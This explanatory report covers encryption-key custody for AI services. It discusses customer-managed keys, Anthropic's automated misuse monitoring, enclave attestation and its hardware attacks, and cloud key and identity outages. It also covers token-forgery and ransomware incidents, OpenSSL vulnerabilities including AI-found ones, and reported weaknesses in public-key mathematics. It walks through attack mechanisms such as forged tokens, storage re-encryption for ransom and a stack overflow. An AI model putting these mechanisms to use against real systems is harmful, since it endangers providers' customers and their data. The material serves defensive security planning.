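Some safeguards against losing a key are easy to adopt. Anthropic requires Azure customers to turn on purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently erasing a deleted key until a waiting period has passed. Customers of either company's API can use different keys for different projects or workspaces, so that losing one key means losing only part of their data. Claude Enterprise accepts only one key for the whole organisation, so an attacker who gained administrator rights over that key in the customer's cloud could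 threaten to destroy every chat stored under it.

Whether holding the key is worth the added risk depends mostly on how well the customer runs its own cloud. A bank with a team that already manages hundreds of keys takes on little extra risk. A company of thirty people, with one administrator who occasionally deletes unused resources, might well be more likely to lose its data by mishandling its own key than through a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic.

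### Keeping the logs as well as the key

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for its most capable models meant storing prompts that customers hadn't wanted stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the rule is needed because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Software that checks each request alone and then discards it would miss the pattern. For example, each request a thief makes with stolen credentials may look ordinary.

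In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as a way around the problem. Customers can store the activity data needed for monitoring in their own cloud account, under their own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alerts to the customer, and the design doesn't require an Anthropic employee to review anything. Customers can choose the storage, the key and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

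EFS gives the customer more than CMEK does, because the customer holds the encrypted records as well as the key. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said in a statement quoted in Anthropic's announcement and in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The detection software still has to read the activity it analyses.

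Customers also take on work and lose features. Help Net Security points out that they now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the monitoring window, which makes it hard to judge whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention* (as of early December 2026), customers on EFS can't submit new batch jobs or run sessions on Anthropic's managed-agent service. Adding a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs (replies forced into a fixed format) on the most capable models.

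The same document allows Anthropic to keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session, whatever arrangement the customer has. This could weaken the main attraction of EFS, which is that records stay with the customer. A bank considering EFS should ask whether an alert sent to its own staff can also lead Anthropic to keep a copy.

### Releasing a key only to approved code

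With both CMEK and EFS, the customer must still trust whatever program the provider runs. Attestation, hardware proof of which code is running, can reduce the trust required. The customer's KMS uses this proof to release a DEK only to an approved program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

AWS has offered a working version since 2020, combining its KMS with its Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows:

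1. The provider packages the decrypting program as an enclave image and computes its measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The customer inspects the program, or has someone else do it, and adds the measurement to the key policy as a condition for Decrypt.
3. When the enclave starts, AWS's Nitro system measures what it has loaded. It signs a document containing the measurement and a public key that the enclave has just created.
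4. The enclave sends this document to the KMS along with the encrypted DEK.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the DEK and re-encrypts it under the enclave's public key.

The machine that hosts the enclave passes these messages along, but neither the machine nor an administrator logged in to it can read the DEK.

Neither the policy Anthropic publishes for AWS nor OpenAI's includes an attestation condition, although OpenAI lets customers add restrictions as long as it can still encrypt and decrypt. Adding the condition wouldn't be useful unless the provider also ran its decrypting software in an enclave and published the software's measurement. Every update would change that measurement, so a provider that updates its software daily would need the customer either to approve each update or to trust a signing key instead of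 individual measurements. The protection would also have to extend to the machines that run the model, since otherwise the plaintext would leave the enclave as soon as the application sent the prompt.

Attestation also relies on the hardware to protect its own secrets. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves built with Intel and AMD processors. In each, they placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, using parts that cost about $50 to $1,000. The processors' memory encryption always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could learn about the contents by comparing ciphertexts, or replay old ciphertexts to the processor as if they were current.

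WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge the proof in step 3 for a program running outside any enclave, and a KMS that trusts that hardware would release the DEK. The attacks need physical access to a server, which Intel and AMD both treat as out of scope for these protections. Neither paper attacked Nitro Enclaves, for which AWS makes the hardware and runs the data centres. Attestation still improves protection against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator, but a customer worried about the data centre's owner has to trust that company's physical security and staff as well as its processors.

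## What happens when the key service or the identity system behind it fails?

If the KMS or the identity system that authenticates its callers is unreachable, an AI provider can't open any encrypted file whose data key isn't already in memory. Other failures can happen while both systems are running. An attacker may steal a credential, or the key that signs credentials, and impersonate someone with permission. Someone may also destroy a key, or encrypt the owner's data under a key the owner doesn't have. These failures need different defences, some of which conflict with each other.

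### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs in Amazon's northern Virginia region (us-east-1) could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services rely on. The fault was in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to bad timing. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect.

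1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote DynamoDB's main entry with its old plan.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up, deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.

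The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers fixed it by hand. They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the region took until the afternoon to recover. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers couldn't renew its "leases" on them. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all and collapsed under the backlog. Virtual machines already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones, and Kubernetes clusters were slow to add capacity.

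The failure that mattered most for encrypted data was in the Security Token Service (STS), which issues short-lived credentials to programs. STS returned errors for 88 minutes that night and for another 88 the next morning, when the problem spread to Amazon's load balancers. AWS doesn't describe a failure of KMS itself, but even a working KMS has to refuse a program with no valid credential. During an STS failure, programs lose access as their credentials expire. If credentials last an hour and expire at evenly spread times, a complete failure would cut off half the programs in 30 minutes and all of them in an hour.

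Business Today (2025) reported that the AI search company Perplexity went down and that its chief executive blamed AWS. Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's operator also reported disruption. ZeroKMS, a key service sold by the smaller company CipherStash, couldn't serve requests in AWS's us-east-1 region for about two hours and then failed intermittently, according to CipherStash's *Ongoing ZeroKMS availability issues in us-east-1* (2025). ZeroKMS runs on AWS, so even a company that chose it to avoid depending on Amazon for its keys still did.

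### Key and identity failures in 2026

Incident reports from Google Cloud (2026) and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describe three later failures that began elsewhere and then reached key or identity services.

| Date in 2026 | Region | Original fault | Effect on keys or identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Azure East US and West US | A surge of requests after engineers repaired a storage problem | Failures in issuing workload identities for about six hours |
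| 7–8 February | Azure West US | A transformer failed, and the switch to generators failed too | Intermittent authentication and secret-retrieval failures in Key Vault |
| 20 August | Google us-west1 (Oregon) | Fibre maintenance cut capacity between data centres | Delays and errors in Cloud KMS and the permission system for 2 hours 22 minutes |

The 3 February failure began with a security measure, an automated job that turned off anonymous access to storage accounts. By mistake, the job included some accounts that hold software needed to set up virtual machines. When engineers restored access, many stalled jobs resumed at once and overloaded the identity service in East US. Programs that got errors retried automatically, which added to the load, and Azure's routing then sent the excess to West US and overloaded the service there too. Microsoft added servers twice without success, then removed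 all traffic and let it back in gradually. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, was among the products affected.

A key service can also fail because of its own software. Microsoft's Key Vault had intermittent problems in West Europe until engineers rolled back to an earlier build, according to a Microsoft incident review republished by the design-software company Graphisoft.

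### How outages add up

Suppose that reading a stored prompt requires the identity service, the KMS and the storage service, and that each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are working for

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so each service is down for about 9 hours, but the product is down for about 26.

The assumption that the services fail independently is false, since all three degraded together in Oregon. The error is harmless in this sum because overlapping outages cause less total downtime for the product than separate ones. If the three services only failed together, the product would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 26.

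The assumption that regions fail independently becomes unsafe when a provider uses it to calculate how much a backup region will reduce downtime. If two regions are each down for 26 hours a year and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about five minutes a year. But if just one of those 26 hours comes from a cause that hits both regions, they will be down together for more than an hour a year, nearly 14 times as long.

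A single fault can disrupt identity checks in many regions at once. During the October 2025 outage in AWS's Virginia region, some customers couldn't sign in to the management console for other regions. Customers in every region lost one way of querying Redshift, a data warehouse, because that method looked up users' groups in Virginia. In June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud's authorisation checks left services unable to retrieve their own data, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. In its incident report, Google attributed the fault to a policy record with blank fields, which was copied worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking software in one region after another.

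Physically separate data centres can also fail together. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail separately. On 29 May 2026, a thunderstorm cut the mains power to all three zones of Azure's West US 2 region. The generators worked, but Microsoft found that the same cooling fault had occurred across zones, and equipment shut down in at least one data centre in each. Neighbouring regions can face the same danger too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes in March that caused outages at AWS facilities in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

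### A second region, or a longer cache

A second region would still have helped in Oregon, where the fault stayed local and Google advised customers to switch. For encrypted data, though, copying the files isn't enough. A KMS key normally belongs to one region, so the copies are unreadable if that region's key service is down. AWS offers "multi-Region" keys, which have the same key material in several places. A provider can also encrypt each DEK twice, under a KEK in each region, and store both results:

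W1 = Enc(KEK1, DEK; A) and W2 = Enc(KEK2, DEK; A)

Either region can then recover the DEK. The provider pays for a second copy of its data, and an attacker needs permission to use only one of the two keys.

Running an application in a second region doesn't help when another company's service fails. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* that when Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to it also had problems. This wasn't a key or identity failure, but the users still couldn't reach their files.

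Caching data encryption keys (DEKs) is cheaper, and it can keep an application running through a short outage. To be sure of running through an outage of 2 hours 22 minutes, the application needs every cached key to remain valid for at least that long after the outage starts. It could keep each DEK for five hours and renew it halfway through, so that none has less than two and a half hours left when an outage begins.

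Caching keys for longer slows revocation. A customer who withdraws permission now waits up to two and a half hours, instead of one, for the KMS to refuse a renewal. An attacker who controls the server and can block its calls to the KMS may be able to use the key for the full five hours, because the application can't tell a blocked call from an outage. Caching also doesn't help an application that has just restarted, because it has no cached keys.

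Two Azure incidents in September 2026 show that caches can help systems recover, but that losing them can cause failures. On 30 September, some network gateways couldn't fetch their configurations, and after about 30 minutes they reconnected using saved copies, according to Microsoft. On 29 September, in Sweden, a routine software deployment cleared a service's caches at a busy hour. Requests to the system behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level, and Azure OpenAI customers had intermittent failures for nearly six hours. A provider that caches DEKs could similarly exceed its KMS quota if all its servers restarted together. Restarting them in stages, and making each one wait longer after every failed call, reduces that risk.

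### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

An outage leaves the data unread. A forged identity can expose it while every service appears to be working.

When someone signs in, the identity system issues a token, a short record of who they are, which service the token is for and when it expires. The system signs the token with a private key, and other services accept any token whose signature is valid. Anyone who steals the private key can therefore create a valid token for any user the key covers.

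In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service this way. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, judged the group to be affiliated with China. The group read mail belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

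The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic system for replacing them, so the old key still worked. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens, the email service accepted it for government and business accounts too.

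The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had written for a type of log that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The attacker didn't have to break any encryption, because the email service was authorized to decrypt the mail for its owner and the forged token identified the attacker as the owner. A customer-managed key would have made no difference, since the email service's request to the KMS would have been genuine. An AI application that relies on an outside identity system has the same weakness. An attacker could use a forged user token to open that user's conversations, or a forged workload identity to request DEKs directly from the KMS.

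The main defence is to keep signing keys in an HSM, where an intruder can't copy them, and to replace them automatically. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had done both for the keys that sign its access tokens. With this setup, every signature depends on the HSM being available, and a botched key replacement can lock users out. An HSM also can't stop an intruder who controls the signing service from requesting signatures, just as a KMS can't stop a hijacked program from requesting decryption.

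### The Entra ID flaw

Hardware-held keys would not have stopped an attack that the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed in September 2025, because it didn't require a stolen key. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), Mollema describes a flaw in Entra ID, the identity system Microsoft provides to organisations. Each organisation has its own "tenant", which should be closed to the others. The attack crossed that boundary:

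1. The attacker used a tenant of their own to request an "actor token", an undocumented type that Microsoft's services use when acting for a user. Microsoft signed it as normal.
2. The attacker placed it inside a second, unsigned token that named a user in the victim's tenant.
3. The attacker sent the result to Azure AD Graph, an old interface to the directory of users. The interface didn't check that the actor token came from the victim's tenant, and treated the attacker as the named user.

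The named user could be a global administrator, who can create accounts and take control of an organisation's Azure subscriptions. An attacker could then grant themselves permission to use the keys in the organisation's Key Vaults. The tokens lasted 24 hours and couldn't be revoked. Azure didn't log the creation of these tokens in the victim's tenant, or record what someone read through the old interface.

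Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused it, but customers had almost no logs they could use to check this themselves.

Customers couldn't have fixed the flaw either, but a provider can limit the damage from a broken identity system. It could, for example, keep its master keys in a different company's cloud from the one that handles employee sign-ins, and give the sign-in system no authority there. The provider would then have to maintain a second set of permissions and rely on another service that must be working before anyone can read a file.

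### Keys deleted and storage locked for ransom

Attackers can also use encryption against the data's owner. In January 2025, the anti-ransomware company Halcyon described such a campaign in *Abusing AWS Native Services*. Halcyon knew of two victims and named the attacker Codefinger. Codefinger had obtained AWS credentials with permission to read and write files in S3, Amazon's storage service. S3 lets a customer supply an encryption key with each request and discards the key after using it. Codefinger generated a key, had S3 re-encrypt the victims' files with it, and demanded payment for the key. It also scheduled the files for deletion within seven days.

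S3 worked as designed throughout. Amazon logged only a value computed from the key, and nobody can recover the key from that value. The victims' own master keys could not decrypt the files because the files were no longer encrypted under them.

Providers that don't use this option can block it with a rule on their storage. AWS announced in November 2025 that the option would be off by default for new S3 storage areas from April 2026. Blocking it doesn't stop an intruder from downloading the files, encrypting them elsewhere and uploading the results. A backup that nobody can alter for a fixed period, kept in a separate account, gives stronger protection. It takes extra storage, though, and can conflict with other promises. For example, a provider that promises customers it will erase their files within 30 days can't keep unalterable copies for 90 days unless it can make them unreadable by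 destroying the keys.

Attackers can also destroy keys deliberately. *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware*, published by Microsoft in August 2025, describes an attack by a group Microsoft calls Storm-0501. The group took over a global administrator's account that had no second sign-in step and used it to take control of the victim's Azure subscriptions. It copied the data and deleted what it could. Some storage was protected from deletion, so the group created a key in a new Key Vault, tried to encrypt that storage with it, and then deleted the key.

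The victim could have restored the deleted key, because Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default. AWS similarly waits between 7 and 30 days before destroying a key, and an administrator can cancel the deletion in that time. But customers can immediately delete key material they imported to AWS, and must then be able to import it again to restore the key.

A waiting period only helps if somebody notices the pending deletion. Applications can't use the key during the wait, so a busy product starts producing errors as soon as its cached DEKs expire. But if the key protects only old backups that the provider opens once every three months, even a 30-day wait will probably pass without a failed request. Scheduling a deletion should therefore alert people whose accounts the same attacker can't control. A longer wait gives them more time to act, but it also delays proof that the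 key is gone for a departing customer who wants it.

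## How do flaws in cryptographic libraries arise, and which ones matter to an AI provider?

Envelope encryption, signed tokens and TLS all rely on a cryptographic library, which is software that performs cryptographic calculations and checks for other programs. An AI application uses one to set up connections with its customers, encrypt their files, and check that it has reached the real key management service or model company.

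A single container often holds several of these libraries. SC Media's *HollowByte vulnerability allows denial-of-service attacks on OpenSSL* (2026) lists the web servers NGINX and Apache, the programming platforms Node.js and Python, and various databases among the software that embeds OpenSSL. A Python application may use one copy of OpenSSL from its operating system and another from the popular Python package "cryptography", which normally includes its own. Google maintains a variant called BoringSSL, and Amazon maintains AWS-LC, which builds on BoringSSL. The languages Go and Erlang have their own TLS code. Updating the operating system's OpenSSL doesn't update the other libraries.

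### How the flaws arise

Most of the flaws below are programming mistakes. Weaknesses in the algorithms themselves are a separate problem.

Many of the mistakes involve memory. OpenSSL is written in C, which doesn't stop a program from reading or writing past the end of the memory it has set aside. Parsing, or working out the structure of incoming data, is especially risky because the data comes from a stranger and often includes a field giving its own length. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014, let anyone send OpenSSL a short message with an overstated length and get back up to 64 KB of whatever was next in memory, which sometimes included passwords and private keys.

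A newer leak is harder to trigger. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes a mistake in how OpenSSL handles DTLS, a form of TLS used for internet calls. If OpenSSL had to resend one message while a larger one was stuck partway through sending, it read from the wrong position and could send leftover memory unencrypted to the other party. An AI provider with a voice product might use DTLS, but one that offers only a website probably doesn't. The OpenSSL project hasn't said whether an attacker can cause the resend.

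HollowByte also exploits a false length, but more crudely. An attacker sends 11 bytes with a header that declares a much larger message, and OpenSSL reserves memory for data that never arrives. Repeating this can use up a quarter of a powerful server's memory. According to SC Media, OpenSSL fixed the problem silently, so a provider that waited for a security advisory wouldn't have known about it.

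Other mistakes cause a library to accept something it should refuse. In June 2026, OpenSSL fixed a typo in the code that replaces an old root certificate with a new one. The code used the new certificate where it should have used the old one, so checking the new certificate against the old one gave almost no protection. An attacker needed privileged credentials to exploit the flaw, and OpenSSL rated its severity Low.

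Failures to check a server's identity are more dangerous for an AI provider, because its own programs act as clients when they call a model company. An impostor between the two would receive the prompts and the credential used to bill for them. The Hacker News' *Critical Erlang/OTP TLS Flaw Could Let Attackers Impersonate Servers* (2026) reports that a flaw in Erlang's TLS code could let someone on the network path impersonate a server and read or change the traffic. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the latest OpenSSL release, on 1 December, also fixed a possible impersonation flaw. It affects connections using Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the name of the site a client wants.

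A library can also give the right answer but reveal a secret through how long it takes. If signing takes slightly longer with some private keys than with others, an attacker who times enough signatures may be able to work out the key. OpenSSL (2025) disclosed such a leak in its code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard. The person who reported it measured a timing signal but didn't try to recover a key over a network. Few AI providers are likely to be exposed, because OpenSSL doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS.

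Finally, the program that calls the library may use it badly. OpenSSL's documentation advises applications not to use its low-level function EVP_Cipher() and to use other functions instead. Until June 2026, OpenSSL silently discarded the nonce when a program used this function with AES-OCB, an alternative to GCM. Every message encrypted under the same key then used the same nonce, which exposes the messages' contents. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]* describes a second problem with the function. For two encryption methods, it could report success on an empty message without checking the authentication tag. Both flaws were in OpenSSL, but they affected only programs that used the discouraged function.

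In December 2025, AWS disclosed a subtler problem in its S3 encryption clients, libraries that encrypt a file before sending it to Amazon's storage. They used GCM correctly but relied on it for something it doesn't promise. A GCM tag shows that nobody without the key has altered the ciphertext. It doesn't show that only one key fits. Someone who knows two keys can construct a single ciphertext C that passes the check under both:

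Dec(K1, C) = file 1 and Dec(K2, C) = file 2.

Encryption that prevents this is called key-committing. The S3 clients were vulnerable when they kept the encrypted data key in a separate file instead of in the stored object's metadata. An attacker who could write to the storage could swap the key, and the next reader would see file 2 with no error. The attacker has to construct the ciphertext, so the attack doesn't reveal a customer's existing contract. But it could make an AI application summarise a different contract from the one a lawyer had approved.

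### CVE-2025-15467, the January 2026 overflow

Known flaws get a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. CVE-2025-15467 was a flaw in OpenSSL's code for reading Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format for encrypted and signed messages that the email encryption system S/MIME uses. An encrypted CMS message typically contains the content key, encrypted for each recipient, followed by the name of the encryption method, its settings and the encrypted content. With GCM, the settings include the nonce, also called the initialization vector.

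Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)*, explains the flaw, which works like this:

1. An attacker writes a CMS message with a nonce that is far too long.
2. An application passes the message to OpenSSL.
3. OpenSSL copies the nonce into a fixed amount of space on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its working values, without checking that it fits.
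4. The excess overwrites whatever is next to that space. The program may crash, or it may run instructions that the attacker has chosen.

The attacker doesn't need a key, because the damage happens when software reads the nonce, which it must do before it can decrypt the content or check the tag. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* notes that the company builds OpenSSL with stack protections, which reduce the risk of an attacker running code but don't prevent a crash.

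The flaw affected OpenSSL 3.0, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. OpenSSL fixed it on 27 January 2026 in versions 3.0.19, 3.3.6, 3.4.4, 3.5.5 and 3.6.1. The older versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 never had it.

OpenSSL rated the flaw High, one step below its top rating. Other organisations score flaws with CVSS, a formula that gives a number up to 10, and this flaw first received 9.8, or "critical". heise's *OpenSSL* attributes that score to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, while AISLE, the company that found the flaw, attributes it to NIST. By March, CISA's score was 8.8, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026). For the lower score, CISA assumed that a user has to do something, such as open a message, before the attack works. The record also notes that demonstration attack code existed.

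For an AI provider, 9.8 may be the better estimate if the provider's software opens messages automatically, since the attacker doesn't have to wait for a person to open one. If nothing in the service reads CMS, neither score matters. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* gives a similar reason for not using CVSS, arguing that the formula doesn't fully account for how likely a given configuration is to be affected.

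### Does untrusted input reach the parser?

Security teams call this question reachability. For CVE-2025-15467, a provider could answer it in four steps:

1. Find every vulnerable copy of OpenSSL in every container, including copies inside other packages.
2. Find out which programs use those copies to read CMS messages.
3. Trace where those programs get the messages, and whether a customer or a stranger could write one.
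4. Check which keys, files and credentials an attacker could use after taking over the program.

The answer can differ between parts of the same product:

| Part of the service | Can an outsider's CMS message reach OpenSSL? |
|---|---|
| Web server that only handles TLS connections | No. Setting up a TLS connection doesn't involve reading CMS messages |
| Service that extracts text from uploaded contracts | Possibly, if it opens documents encrypted for a recipient's certificate and uses OpenSSL to do so |
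| Assistant that decrypts a customer's S/MIME email | Yes. Anyone who knows the customer's address can send one |
| Job that restores the provider's own CMS-encrypted backups | Only if the attacker can replace a backup |

The email assistant is the worst case, because one message could give an attacker control of a program that can read the mailbox and is authorised to request data keys from the key management service.

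Which products are exposed depends on the flaw. In June, OpenSSL fixed another High-severity flaw, CVE-2026-45447, in a function that verifies signatures in PKCS#7, the format from which CMS developed. OpenSSL could free memory that the calling program was still using. PDF signatures commonly use one of these formats, so a product that checks signatures on uploaded contracts might call the faulty function even if it never decrypts a CMS message. The flaw did not affect programs that verify signatures with OpenSSL's newer CMS functions.

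A provider can easily conclude by mistake that attackers can't reach a flaw in its systems. OpenSSL's first advisory for CVE-2025-15467 named only one type of CMS message, AuthEnvelopedData. In February, Jan Lübbe of the engineering company Pengutronix found that an older type, EnvelopedData, could trigger the same overflow. A provider that had ruled itself out because it accepted only the older type would have been wrong for four weeks, until OpenSSL corrected the advisory. Reachability helps a provider decide what to update first, but an easy update is worth installing even when the flaw seems unreachable.

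### Flaws found with AI

AISLE sells an automated system that uses AI to find software flaws. It says the system found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026, and it later claimed five of the seven fixed in April. Both claims match OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, which names the people who reported each flaw. OpenSSL also credits a researcher from another company for one of the January flaws and three of AISLE's five in April.

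| 2026 release | Flaws | Credited at least partly to AISLE | Credited at least partly to work by or with a large AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| April | 7 | 5 | 1 (Anthropic) |
| June | 17 | 2 | 8 (Anthropic) |
| August | 9 | 0 | 2 (OpenAI, with the security firm Trail of Bits) |

(Tencent, whose security researchers shared two of April's credits and one of June's, is not in the last column.)

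In April, AISLE argued that its combination of several models finds more flaws than a single powerful model, since it had reported five to Anthropic's one. By June, Anthropic had the higher count. Neither count is a good test of the two approaches, because nobody gave the companies the same code and budget. The credits also record who reported a flaw, but usually not how they found it. Seven of Anthropic's eight credits in June went to one employee, Alex Gaynor, and only the eighth, for the High-severity signature flaw, names Claude.

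Most of the flaws AISLE found are minor. OpenSSL rated ten of the January flaws Low, one Moderate and one High. It rated all five of the April flaws Low, and Simo Sorce, an engineer at Red Hat, reported the only Moderate flaw that month. AISLE's article gives one of its five April flaws a CVSS score of 9.1. That flaw makes OpenSSL read up to 15 extra bytes, which can crash a program but doesn't reveal the bytes to anyone.

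Still, the January finds are impressive. AISLE dates three of the flaws to 1998–2000, in a passage that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). More than two decades of auditing, including by teams at Google, had missed them. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, praised the quality of AISLE's reports. Not all AI-generated reports are good, however. heise points out that the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws after a flood of useless reports.

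The pace hasn't slowed since August. OpenSSL fixed 14 flaws in September, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's article *「OpenSSL」に14件のセキュリティ欠陥、修正版が公開。「OpenSSL 3.0」はサポート終了* (2026), and Linuxiac counts 16 in December. That makes 75 flaws fixed in six releases, about one release every two months. Attackers can search the same public code with similar tools, and each fix shows them where an unpatched copy is weak.

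### Validated code and patched code

Some customers, especially US government agencies, require cryptography validated under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard that also grades hardware security modules. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of a cryptographic module, and a programme run by the US and Canadian governments issues a certificate. The tests check, among other things, whether approved algorithms give correct results, whether the module tests itself, and how it handles keys. Passing them doesn't show that the code is free of flaws, and the certificate covers only code inside a defined boundary.

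OpenSSL's validated module contains algorithms such as AES and RSA, but not the code for TLS connections and CMS messages. CVE-2025-15467 was a flaw in the CMS code, so it didn't affect the module. But a provider that used the validated module with a vulnerable version of the library was as exposed as any other user of that version.

Of the 45 flaws in the table above, only three affected any version of the module. Two of those affect version 3.1.2, which has OpenSSL's active FIPS 140-3 certificate:

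- CVE-2026-31790 can send leftover memory to another party when an RSA operation fails. A program can avoid this by checking the other party's public key first.
- CVE-2026-42770 can let an attacker recover a private key over several exchanges, but only for an uncommon type of Diffie-Hellman key. OpenSSL considers few systems exposed.

A provider can keep the validated version of the module, which has two known flaws, or replace it with corrected code, which is not the version named on the certificate.

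Providers can avoid most of this conflict by updating the rest of the library and leaving the validated module unchanged. IT-Branschen's *OpenSSL* reports that the module works with several OpenSSL 3.x versions. A provider could use it with an up-to-date release of OpenSSL 3.5, which will receive public fixes until April 2030. That would remove CVE-2025-15467 and nearly all the other flaws, but not the two inside the module.

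Providers still using OpenSSL 3.0 lost both their active FIPS validation and their free updates in September 2026. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* gives 21 September as the end date for its two certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, which cover module versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9. After that date, a certificate moves to a historical list. The software still runs, but it no longer satisfies customers who require an active certificate. OpenSSL had stopped releasing public fixes for version 3.0 of the library two weeks earlier.

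OpenSSL has submitted a newer module, version 3.5.4, for FIPS 140-3 validation, but that version predates the fixes for both flaws in 3.1.2. Unless OpenSSL amends the submission, the new module will have the same flaws when it receives its certificate. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made container images, warned customers that switching to a module with a new certificate number might require another compliance review, and advised them to ask their auditors before upgrading.

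## Which protections fall if the mathematics of an algorithm weakens?

An update can fix a coding mistake in OpenSSL, but not a weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm, because every correct implementation has the same weakness. To fix that, both ends of a connection have to switch to a different algorithm. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses of this kind in cryptography that protects the internet.

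Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large primes p and q. Multiplying p by q is easy, but recovering them from N is impractical if N is large enough. With elliptic curves, the private key is a whole number k and the public key is a point Q = kG, where G is a fixed starting point on the curve. The best published general method for recovering k from Q takes about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve. The most common 256-bit curves are P-256 and Curve25519. (Curve25519 goes by the name X25519 in key exchange and Ed25519 in signatures.)

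Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and haven't published one.

### The announcements of 2–5 December 2026

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) immediately. PQC algorithms are public-key algorithms that use different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves and were originally meant to withstand future quantum computers. As a second reason to switch, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to the press release reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

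The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). That day, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing a faster migration to post-quantum cryptography (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). Those eight companies include the suppliers of most AI providers' models, servers and key management.

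NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and urging organisations to speed up their transition. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027, years sooner than they had intended, starting with the most critical.

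The companies and agencies have not disclosed which algorithms are weaker, how much an attack would cost, or how the researchers found the attack. More detail may be slow to come. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances for any work that continues.

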